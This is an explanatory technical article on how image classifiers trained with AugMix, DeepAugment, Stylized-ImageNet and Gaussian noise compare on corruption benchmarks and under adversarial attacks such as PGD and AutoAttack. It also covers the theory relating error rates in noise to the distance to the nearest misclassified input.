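# How image classifiers trained with AugMix, DeepAugment, Stylized-ImageNet and Gaussian noise fare under adversarial attack

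## What corruption robustness and adversarial robustness measure

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Much of the research on how classifiers fail uses two public collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has a thousand classes of photographs, which networks commonly process at 224 by 224 pixels. A neural network that classifies the clean test images well often does much worse on noisy, blurred or hand-drawn versions of the same things.

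Data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, narrows that gap. The simplest kind adds Gaussian noise, an independent random number, to every pixel value. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of a photograph. DeepAugment runs photographs through image-processing networks with randomly distorted weights, and Stylized-ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the texture of a painting. Researchers usually compare these methods with standard training, which uses clean images with only random crops and flips.

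Unlike a common corruption such as noise, an adversarial attack targets a particular network and picture. It computes a change, usually too small to notice, that makes the network misclassify that picture. People use the word "robustness" both for accuracy on noisy pictures and for accuracy under attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observed in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that the adversarial sense became so popular that many papers treat it as the only one.

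### An average and a worst case

Write f for the classifier, x for a picture and y for its correct label. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big(P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big)$$

where D is the source of the test pictures and C is a set of corruptions such as fog or motion blur. The inner probability is the accuracy on pictures with one corruption c, and the outer expectation averages over corruptions, ideally in proportion to how often each occurs in the world. Nothing about f influences the choice of c, so every model faces the same corrupted pictures.

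In the adversarial case the attacker adds a change δ to the picture, and may choose any δ whose size stays within an attack radius ε. Two measures of size are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change (square every pixel value's change, add them up, take the root). Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so one step of an ordinary 8-bit image file is 1/255. Robust accuracy over N test images is then

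$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big)$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p names the norm. A picture therefore counts only if the classifier gets it right under every permitted change, which is also how *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) words the definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the minimum outside the probability, which would mean a single change shared by all pictures. Commonly used attacks compute a separate change for each picture, so the per-image formula fits them.

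Suppose a classifier gets a photograph wrong under one in a million of the permitted changes. Random draws will almost never include such a change, so average accuracy over them will look perfect. The photograph still contributes zero to robust accuracy, because that measure requires the classifier to be correct under every permitted change.

Corruption robustness is an average, which is easy to measure by corrupting the images, running the network and counting the correct answers. Adversarial robustness is a worst case, and computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note. Researchers instead run an attack and report the share of images the network still classifies correctly, which is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. A result of 2% therefore means the true figure is 2% or lower, while a result of 60% could mean either that the network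 is robust or that the attack is weak.

### ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-R and mCE

ImageNet-C is the standard test of corruption robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The types fall into noise, blur, weather and digital groups, and include snow, frosted glass, pixelation and JPEG compression. To score a model they take its error rate E for corruption c at each severity s, add up the five rates, and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick:

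$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps a hard corruption like fog from outweighing a mild one like brightness in the average. Papers report mean corruption error (mCE) as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, the network used in a large share of later experiments, scores 76.7 when trained only on clean ImageNet, and its individual corruption errors range from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur.

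A network's mCE depends on both its accuracy on clean images and how much corruption reduces that accuracy. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet 43.5%, so part of ResNet-50's better mCE comes from its higher clean accuracy. After subtracting each network's clean error from its corruption error, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets.

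They also released CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same idea to CIFAR-10. The mCE on CIFAR-10-C is normally a plain average of error rates, without the AlexNet denominator used for ImageNet-C, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. ImageNet-R collects renditions of ImageNet classes, such as paintings and cartoons, and uses no corruption functions. Its score is an ordinary error rate.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's test corruptions and want researchers to declare it when they do. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruption types, so a model trained on Gaussian noise is tested partly on a corruption used in its training.

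### How PGD searches for the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the contest between attacker and defender as one objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is adversarial training, which trains the network on images that an attack has altered to raise the loss.

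Projected gradient descent, PGD, is the usual way to approach the inner maximum. For an L-infinity radius each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

and the procedure runs as follows.

1. Begin at the original picture or at a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For every pixel value it gives the direction, up or down, that makes the network more wrong.
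3. Move every pixel value by the step size α in that direction. Under L-infinity only the sign of the gradient counts, so all values move by the same amount. Under L2 the step follows the gradient itself, at a fixed length.
4. Project, which is the Π in the formula: pull the result back inside the radius and into the valid range of pixel values. Take a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, with radius 8 and step size 2. Four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would make it 110, and projection returns it to 108.
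5. Go back to the gradient and repeat for the chosen number of steps.

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes a single gradient step of size ε and stops, a shortcut that overstates robustness.

More steps and more starting points make PGD stronger. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255 with step size 2/255, accuracy was 50.0% after 7 steps and 45.8% after 20. A restart runs the attack again from a new random point, and an image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails. On MNIST's handwritten digits, 20 restarts of a 100-step attack lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

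### AutoAttack

That conjecture turned out to depend on how PGD is set up. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions.

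AutoAttack, their remedy, runs four attacks with fixed settings.

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, and at set checkpoints halves the step if progress has stalled and resumes from the best point so far. It runs for 100 iterations.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same step rule with a different loss, and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes that the network scores highest.
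- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again with nine targets.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box method: it sees only the network's output scores and never its gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per picture.

The difference of logits ratio, DLR, is the loss that fixes the rounding problem. In its untargeted form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

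where the z are the network's raw output scores, y is the correct class, and π₁ and π₃ mark the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies top and bottom alike, so the loss does not move.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that have survived so far, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein combined several attacks for two reasons. First, any single attack can fail badly on some model. On one CIFAR-10 defence from 2020, APGD-CE left accuracy at 89.48% while the DLR attack reduced it to 0.00%. Second, attacks of similar strength may succeed on different images. Against another defence, the two best attacks left accuracy at 32.34% and 20.44%, but only 18.50% of images survived all four. AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and more than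 ten points lower for 13 of them.

AutoAttack remains competitive with newer attacks under L-infinity. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared it with larger ensembles built from newer attacks. On 13 models at the usual L-infinity radii, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.2 points more on average. Under L2 it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points less, and one ImageNet model kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack but 15.5% under the newer ensemble. Most of these models were adversarially trained, and none used the augmentation methods described above. The choice of attack hardly matters for a network that plain PGD already reduces to zero accuracy, but it does matter when a model appears to keep some accuracy.

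### One radius, different image sizes

An L-infinity radius ε limits each pixel value separately, so an attacker has more values to change in a larger image. If all d values change by ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√d. At a radius of 1/255, this length is 0.22 for a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, and 1.52 for a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528. The table gives the largest L2 length that each L-infinity radius permits.

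| L-infinity radius | 32×32 (CIFAR-10) | 128×128 | 224×224 (usual for ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 1.74 | 3.04 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 3.48 | 6.09 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 6.96 | 12.17 |

An L∞ attack at 1/255 can be about seven times as long in L2 on a full-size ImageNet photograph as on a CIFAR-10 image, and nearly as long as an 8/255 attack on CIFAR-10. The same radius is therefore a different test on the two datasets. Image size also varies within ImageNet experiments, since some researchers shrink the photographs to save computing time, and the same radius allows a smaller L2 perturbation at 128×128 than at 224×224.

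A model that withstands every L2 change up to 0.22 on CIFAR-10 also withstands every L-infinity change up to 1/255. The reverse does not hold, because an L2 attack can change a single pixel value by the whole 0.22, or about 55 steps in an 8-bit file. The usual L2 radii are 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. Each amounts to roughly 2/255 per pixel value when spread evenly over the image.

### Reading accuracy across radii

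Accuracy at a single radius is one point on a curve that starts at clean accuracy, where the radius is zero, and falls as the radius grows. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) compute the curve by using a binary search to find the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds on each picture. Accuracy at radius ε is then the share of pictures whose smallest radius is larger than ε. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) uses the same procedure.

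*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the curve of accuracy against perturbation size until accuracy reaches 0%, which also tests whether the attack works. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale can turn any image uniformly grey, so if a classifier still seems accurate under such an attack, the attack is broken.

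The ranking of classifiers can change with the attack radius. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, ran PGD on small CIFAR-10 networks. At 1/255, adversarial training had higher accuracy than a rival method with a provable loss, 62% to 57%. It had lower accuracy at 4/255, 32% to 43%, and at 8/255, 8% to 27%. A paper that tested only one of these radii could have favored either method. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L-infinity radius for ten larger ImageNet models, each model moved by at least two places in the ranking.

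In the experiment by Risse and colleagues, the network with standard training had 40% accuracy at 1/255, 1% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. "Near zero" accuracy at the usual radii, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, means a percent or two at most, which on CIFAR-10 is far worse than the 10% expected from random guessing. These radii are not unreasonably large. Risse and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 images from different classes were 0.27 apart in L-infinity, more than eight times 8/255. The best adversarially trained models that Scionis and colleagues tested with AutoAttack kept 67.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.9% on ImageNet at these radii.

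Two models that both score near zero at 8/255 may still differ at smaller radii, which a table with only the 8/255 column cannot show. For a network like the one with standard training above, nearly all the possible difference in accuracy is at radii below 4/255, and much of it is below 1/255. Radii under 1/255 are smaller than the steps between pixel values in an 8-bit image file, so an attack at 0.25/255 exists only in the floating-point numbers that enter the network, and saving the image as an 8-bit file would round it off.

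## How the four augmentation methods work and what they gain on corrupted and redrawn images

Where adversarial training puts a maximum inside the training objective, data augmentation puts an average. Let a be a random alteration of an image and A the distribution that it comes from. The objective is then

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\big[L(\theta,a(x),y)\big]$$

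with the weights θ and the loss L as before. AugMix, DeepAugment, Stylized-ImageNet and Gaussian noise differ mainly in A, though AugMix also adds a term to the loss.

Choosing A is hard because the network must do well on corruptions that were absent from training. Training on some types of blur, for example, can leave a network no better at classifying images with other types of blur. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, attribute this to the network memorising the particular distortions in its training set and learning little else. They therefore varied the distortions so much that memorising them is of little use.

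### AugMix

AugMix alters each photograph with simple operations such as rotating, shifting and posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels).

1. Draw three operations at random, each with a random strength. A rotation might be 2° one time and −15° the next.
2. Apply only the first operation, or the first two in a row, or all three, with equal probability. The result is one "chain".
3. Do this three times, starting from the original photograph each time.
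4. Draw three mixing weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, and take the weighted average of the three chains, pixel by pixel.
5. Draw a number m between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution and blend the average with the original:

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x_{\text{orig}}+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

Suppose a pixel value is 0.80 in the photograph and 0.60, 0.90 and 0.20 in the three chains. With mixing weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chains average to 0.61, and with m = 0.4 the final value is 0.69. Both distributions have a single parameter α, which is 1 by default. At that setting, every set of mixing weights is equally likely and m is uniform between 0 and 1, so the original photograph makes up half of the final image on average.

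Averaging several short chains of operations with the original image keeps the result close enough to it to be recognisable. A long chain gives plenty of variety but soon produces pictures that look like nothing in the dataset.

For AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues took the operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for good augmentation policies. They removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of the image), because these may overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They also used no noise or blur operations. AugMix training therefore includes none of the 15 test corruptions, whereas training on Gaussian noise includes one of them.

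The second part of the method is a consistency loss. At each training step AugMix makes two altered copies of the photograph, and the network produces class probabilities for all three images. Call these p_orig, p₁ and p₂, and let M be their average. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_1;p_2)$$

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big)$$

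where λ sets the weight of the second term, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for all three images and grows as they disagree. Take a two-class problem in which the network gives the right class 0.9 for the photograph, 0.9 for one copy and 0.3 for the other. The average is 0.7, the three KL terms are 0.116, 0.116 and 0.339 (in natural logarithms), and JS is 0.19.

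Only the original photograph enters the ordinary classification loss. The altered copies affect the weights only through the JS term, which encourages the network to make similar predictions for the copies and the photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues chose JS over a plain KL term partly because it is bounded. They give the logarithm of the number of classes as the upper bound, but because the term compares only three distributions, it can't exceed log 3, or about 1.1. A badly garbled copy therefore can't dominate the loss.

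To find out which ingredients matter, they trained a Wide ResNet, a common CIFAR-10 network, with parts of the method switched off.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 |
| One random chain of operations | 17.0 |
| One random chain, with the JS loss | 14.7 |
| Mixed chains, without the JS loss | 13.1 |
| AugMix (mixed chains and the JS loss) | 11.2 |

Randomly varied operations, without mixing or the JS loss, account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained. They contribute much less on ImageNet, where they lowered mCE from 80.6 to 76.1, while full AugMix lowered it to 68.4.

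AugMix cut CIFAR-10-C error from 28.4% to 12.4%, according to the paper's introduction. The average over the four networks in its results table fell from 29.0% to 12.5%. Error on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed about the same, at 5.1% against 5.4% for standard training. Adversarial training, tested for comparison, left CIFAR-10-C error at 27.2% and raised clean error to 17.3%.

### DeepAugment

AugMix applies hand-written operations to the pixels. DeepAugment, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), instead distorts images by passing them through neural networks that it has damaged. It uses two existing image-to-image networks: EDSR, which increases the resolution of images, and CAE, which compresses and reconstructs them. Without the damage, either network would return something close to its input.

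DeepAugment distorts the network's weights and its activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer while the network processes a picture. It may set weights to zero, negate them, transpose them or otherwise scramble them. It may also drop some activations at random, flip them or change their sign. A random subset of these distortions applies at any time. In the pseudocode, each image has a 5% chance of triggering a new set of distorted weights, so one set is used for about 20 images on average. The activation distortions change with every image. The resulting pictures have odd colours, smears and textures, but a person can still tell what they show.

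DeepAugment saves its altered images to disk. The classifier then trains on the original ImageNet together with an EDSR copy and a CAE copy, which triples the number of images. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for training and testing robust vision models, cuts training from 90 passes over the data to 30 to keep the number of training steps the same. AugMix alters a photograph anew each time it comes up in training, whereas DeepAugment uses the same two altered versions throughout, apart from the usual crops and flips.

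Both copies contribute. In the supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness*, a ResNet-50 trained with the EDSR copy alone has an mCE of 64.0, with the CAE copy alone 67.0, and with both 60.4, against 76.7 for standard training. The choice of EDSR and CAE doesn't seem to be essential. The same supplement describes Noise2Net, which replaces them with small untrained networks whose weights are random numbers:

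$$\mathrm{Block}(x)=x+\epsilon\,f_{\Theta}(x),\qquad \epsilon\sim U(0.375,\,0.75)$$

Here f_Θ is a random network, ε (unrelated to the attack radius) sets how strongly it changes the image, and each image passes through four such blocks. Noise2Net draws new weights for every batch, so it needs no saved dataset. Training with it gave 57.6% error on ImageNet-R, about the same as the 57.8% for EDSR and CAE together. This suggests that an untrained network can supply distortions as useful as those of trained ones.

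### Stylized-ImageNet

Stylized-ImageNet came out of a study of whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and networks on 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50.

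They argued that ImageNet doesn't require networks to learn shape. If fur and feathers are enough to identify most animals, a network can score well by learning those textures. So they made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which texture doesn't help identify the object. They repainted each photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, using a fast style-transfer method called AdaIN. AdaIN encodes both pictures with a trained network, shifts and scales each feature of the photograph so that its mean and spread match the painting's, and decodes the result back into an image. The outlines of the objects mostly survive, but the surfaces come from the painting. Because each painting is chosen without regard to the photograph's class, its brushstrokes carry no information about the label.

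To check that texture had become useless in Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues trained modified networks that can only use small patches of the image, 9 by 9 pixels at the smallest. The network limited to the smallest patches reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet (the right class is among its five best guesses) but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet. A full ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylized images, so they still contain enough information for a network that can combine distant parts of a picture. Training on Stylized-ImageNet also raised the ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 22% to 81%.

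Training on stylized images alone gave a top-1 accuracy of 60.18% on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 76.13% for standard training. Training on the stylized and original images together gave 74.59%, and most later comparisons use this joint version. A further round of training on the original images alone raised accuracy to 76.72%, slightly above the standard network.

Geirhos and colleagues tested the network trained only on stylized images against noise, contrast changes, filtering and geometric distortions, none of which were used in its training. It beat the standard network on almost all of them but not on blur, possibly because paintings are full of sharp edges and fine strokes.

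### Gaussian noise

Adding Gaussian noise is the oldest and simplest of the four methods. For a picture x with d pixel values between 0 and 1, the altered picture is

$$\tilde{x}=\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^{2}I)$$

Gaussian noise augmentation adds an independent random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Clipping then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

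The only setting is σ, and it matters a great deal. About two thirds of the random numbers lie between −σ and σ, so σ = 0.1 typically changes a pixel value by up to 25 steps on the 0–255 scale. Before clipping, the whole change has an L2 length of about σ√d, where d is the number of pixel values in the image. For a 224×224 colour image at σ = 0.1 that is roughly 39, thirteen times the usual limit of 3 for L2 attacks. The direction of the change is random and does not depend on the network.

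Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) argue in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* mainly that earlier work had used plain noise badly. A study from the previous year trained an Inception network from scratch, adding noise to every image with σ drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum, and found only a small improvement on corrupted images. Rusak and colleagues instead started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and added noise to half of each batch, leaving the other half clean to protect clean accuracy. They tuned σ over nine values based on the noise levels in ImageNet-C and found that a single fixed σ worked better than a mixture.

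With those changes, they report, Gaussian or speckle noise was enough to beat almost every earlier defence for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. They changed the architecture, the starting point, the share of noisy images and the sampling of σ all at once, so we can't tell from the comparison with the earlier attempt how much each change contributed. They also took the candidate values for σ from the benchmark itself, which tunes the method towards the test, though without training on the test images. AugMix's designers took some trouble to avoid such tuning.

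EasyRobust lists Gaussian noise training among its methods, but its results table has no row for it. The comparisons that follow instead use speckle noise, a close relative with results for the same network. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel value by (1 + z), where z is a random number from a bell curve, so bright areas become noisier and black stays black. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C include Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, but not speckle noise. The EasyRobust table also includes ANT, with an mCE of 63.37 and 39.02% accuracy on ImageNet-R, but ANT is a different method because it trains a second network to find noise that will cause the classifier to make mistakes.

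### Gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R

The table compares ResNet-50 networks. The AugMix, DeepAugment and stylized training figures come from Mao and colleagues, who tested the officially released weights. The standard training row comes from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. The speckle row comes from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, with error rates converted to accuracies.

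| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 | 76.7 | 35.4 |
| Speckle noise | 75.8 | 68.3 | 37.9 |
| Stylized plus original images | 74.59 | 69.32 | 41.45 |
| AugMix | 77.54 | 65.27 | 41.04 |
| DeepAugment | 76.66 | 60.37 | 42.17 |

The table combines numbers from three sources, which appear comparable but need some care. *The Many Faces of Robustness* also tested AugMix, DeepAugment and style transfer, and its figures agree with those of Mao and colleagues to within about 0.1 point on both test sets. Its baseline has the same mCE, 76.7, and a slightly higher ImageNet-R accuracy, 36.1%. The AugMix paper, however, starts from a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 80.6, although that network has the same clean error, 23.9%. A gain in mCE therefore has to be measured against the baseline in the same experiment, since the four-point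 difference between these two standard networks is half the gain from speckle noise.

Retraining also changes the results. Using their own recipe, Mao and colleagues measured ImageNet-R accuracies of 43.34% for AugMix and 42.80% for DeepAugment, which reverses the order in the table. DeepAugment still did better on ImageNet-C, scoring 60.27 against AugMix's 64.14 (lower is better). From the ImageNet-R column, I would conclude that AugMix, DeepAugment and stylized training are about equally good and that noise is worse.

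The next table shows which types of corruption account for the gains. It averages the per-corruption errors from *The Many Faces of Robustness* by group instead of over all 15 corruptions. As before, AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82 | 81 | 69 | 78 |
| Speckle noise | 51 | 78 | 68 | 73 |
| Stylized plus original images | 67 | 75 | 66 | 69 |
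| AugMix | 67 | 67 | 64 | 64 |
| DeepAugment | 49 | 68 | 58 | 63 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 56 | 55 | 56 |

Training with speckle noise helps a lot on noise corruptions and little on others. Rusak and colleagues deny that their methods merely overfit to noise, and the speckle-trained network does improve somewhat on the digital group, but nearly three quarters of its total gain comes from the three noise corruptions, which are similar to what it trained on. AugMix improves results on all four groups, including noise and blur, which its operations exclude.

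DeepAugment does best on noise, although it was not designed to add any. Its noise score of 49 is slightly better than that of the network trained on speckle noise. This may be because the damaged super-resolution and compression networks leave grain and blocky artefacts in the images. Its largest gain outside the noise group is on pixelation, from 77 to 48, which is consistent with that explanation.

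The methods also combine well. DeepAugment with AugMix has an mCE of 53.6. In the AugMix experiments, adding stylized images lowered mCE from 68.4 to 64.9 but also reduced clean accuracy by 2.8 points.

ImageNet-R is a harder test, with 30,000 pictures of 200 ImageNet classes that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected mainly from Flickr, using search terms such as "cartoons", "origami" and "tattoos". A standard ResNet-50 has 7.9% error on ordinary photographs of those classes and 63.9% on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment reduces the ImageNet-R error to 57.8%, and DeepAugment with AugMix, the best of these methods, reduces it to 53.2%. Using a larger network helps about as much as AugMix alone, since a ResNet-152 with standard training has 58.7% error and a ResNet-50 with AugMix has 58.9%.

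The gains carry over to some real photographs. On 1,000 naturally blurry pictures from Flickr, error fell from 58.7% with standard training to 54.4% with AugMix and 54.2% with DeepAugment. When classifiers trained on North American shop fronts were tested on French ones, AugMix lowered error only slightly, from 56.7% with standard training to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%.

Adversarial training does badly on ImageNet-C. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *The Many Faces of Robustness* has an mCE of 94.0 and misclassifies 46.2% of clean images. A better adversarially trained network in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* has an mCE of 84.7, which is still worse than standard training. On ImageNet-R, the first network is 4.7 points less accurate than its baseline, while the second is 4.9 points more accurate than its own.

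### Random changes and the model's gradient

All four methods sample their changes at random, and none uses the classifier's gradient to choose them. The altered images for DeepAugment and Stylized-ImageNet are saved to disk before the classifier begins to train. Gaussian noise depends on σ and a random number generator. AugMix's JS loss depends on the classifier's outputs for the altered images, but the gradient of that loss only updates the classifier's weights and doesn't affect the choice of operations, their strengths or the mixing weights.

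PGD adversarial training, by contrast, computes a new attack against the current weights at every step. If the network becomes sensitive to a particular pattern of pixel changes, the next attack will probably exploit it, and training will then counteract the sensitivity. Random augmentation has no such feedback, so a sensitivity remains unless the random changes happen to expose it.

The methods also differ in the changes they can produce. Rotations, shifts and posterizing are each controlled by a few numbers, while an attacker can set all 150,528 pixel values of a 224×224 color image separately. Gaussian noise is the only one of the four methods that changes every pixel value independently, so it can shift the image in any direction in pixel space. This is one reason it has a larger role than the others in the theory of adversarial robustness.

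There are still some grounds for expecting a benefit under attack. The JS loss trains AugMix networks to give similar answers to similar images, and their predictions are steadier on CIFAR-10-P, a set of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. Standard networks changed their answer between neighbouring frames 4.3% of the time, adversarially trained networks 2.2% and AugMix networks 1.6%. When Hendrycks and colleagues added single wave patterns to CIFAR-10 images, the standard network's error exceeded 80% for fine, high-frequency patterns, and the AugMix network was far more accurate. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* describes adversarial changes as high-frequency signals, and it found that adversarially trained networks rely more on low frequencies and shape. Stylized training also makes a network rely more on shape.

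These resemblances all involve image changes made without regard to the network. Mao and colleagues group the methods in their toolkit by the type of robustness each is meant to provide, and list AugMix, DeepAugment and Stylized-ImageNet only under distribution shift.

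## What theory says random augmentation can do against a worst-case attack

The distance from an image to the nearest input that a network misclassifies depends on both how often random changes fool the network and the shape of the region where it is wrong. The clearest results concern Gaussian noise, because its geometry is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Noise errors and the distance to the nearest mistake

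Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, call the set of inputs that a network misclassifies its error set, E. Accuracy in noise depends on how often a noisy copy of an image lands in E, and accuracy under an L2 attack depends on the distance from the clean image to the nearest point of E. For a linear classifier, E is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary, so that frequency and that distance determine each other.

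Suppose the boundary is at distance d from the picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noisy copy crosses the boundary when this number exceeds d. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. Solving for d gives

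$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For a linear classifier with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the distance d to the nearest error is 0.23. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. The classifier is right on 99% of random changes of about that length, yet its nearest error is more than twenty times closer, because almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary.

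For each L2 distance, the table gives the error rate in noise that a linear classifier needs for its nearest misclassified input to be that far away.

| Distance to the nearest mistake | Noise with σ = 0.1 | Noise with σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 3 in 10 million | 2.3% |
| 1.0 | 8 in 10²⁴ | 3 in 100,000 |

To withstand attacks at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, a classifier's error rate on an image under noise of σ = 0.1 must be at most 3 in 10 million. Training on noise doesn't bring the rate close to this for most images. In a network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000. For those images, the formula puts the decision boundary at most 0.31 away.

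Stronger noise makes the required error rate much easier to reach, but it also makes the images harder to classify. At σ = 0.15, a noise-trained network correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images, and at σ = 0.25 test accuracy fell to 62.2%. These figures are averages, and some images have far lower error rates than others. Under the formula, noise training could therefore protect some images at small radii, and Ford and colleagues measured a moderate gain.

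The same arithmetic applies to L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of radius 1/255 has an L2 length of at most 0.22, so an attack needs a radius of at least about 1.07/255 to reach a boundary at distance 0.23. If the boundary depends about equally on every pixel value, roughly that radius is enough. Surviving 8/255 would then require d = 1.74, and the error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 would have to be below 1 in 10⁶⁷.

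Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest mistake. For most images, the distance to that mistake was close to what the formula predicts. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with mistakes further away than predicted.

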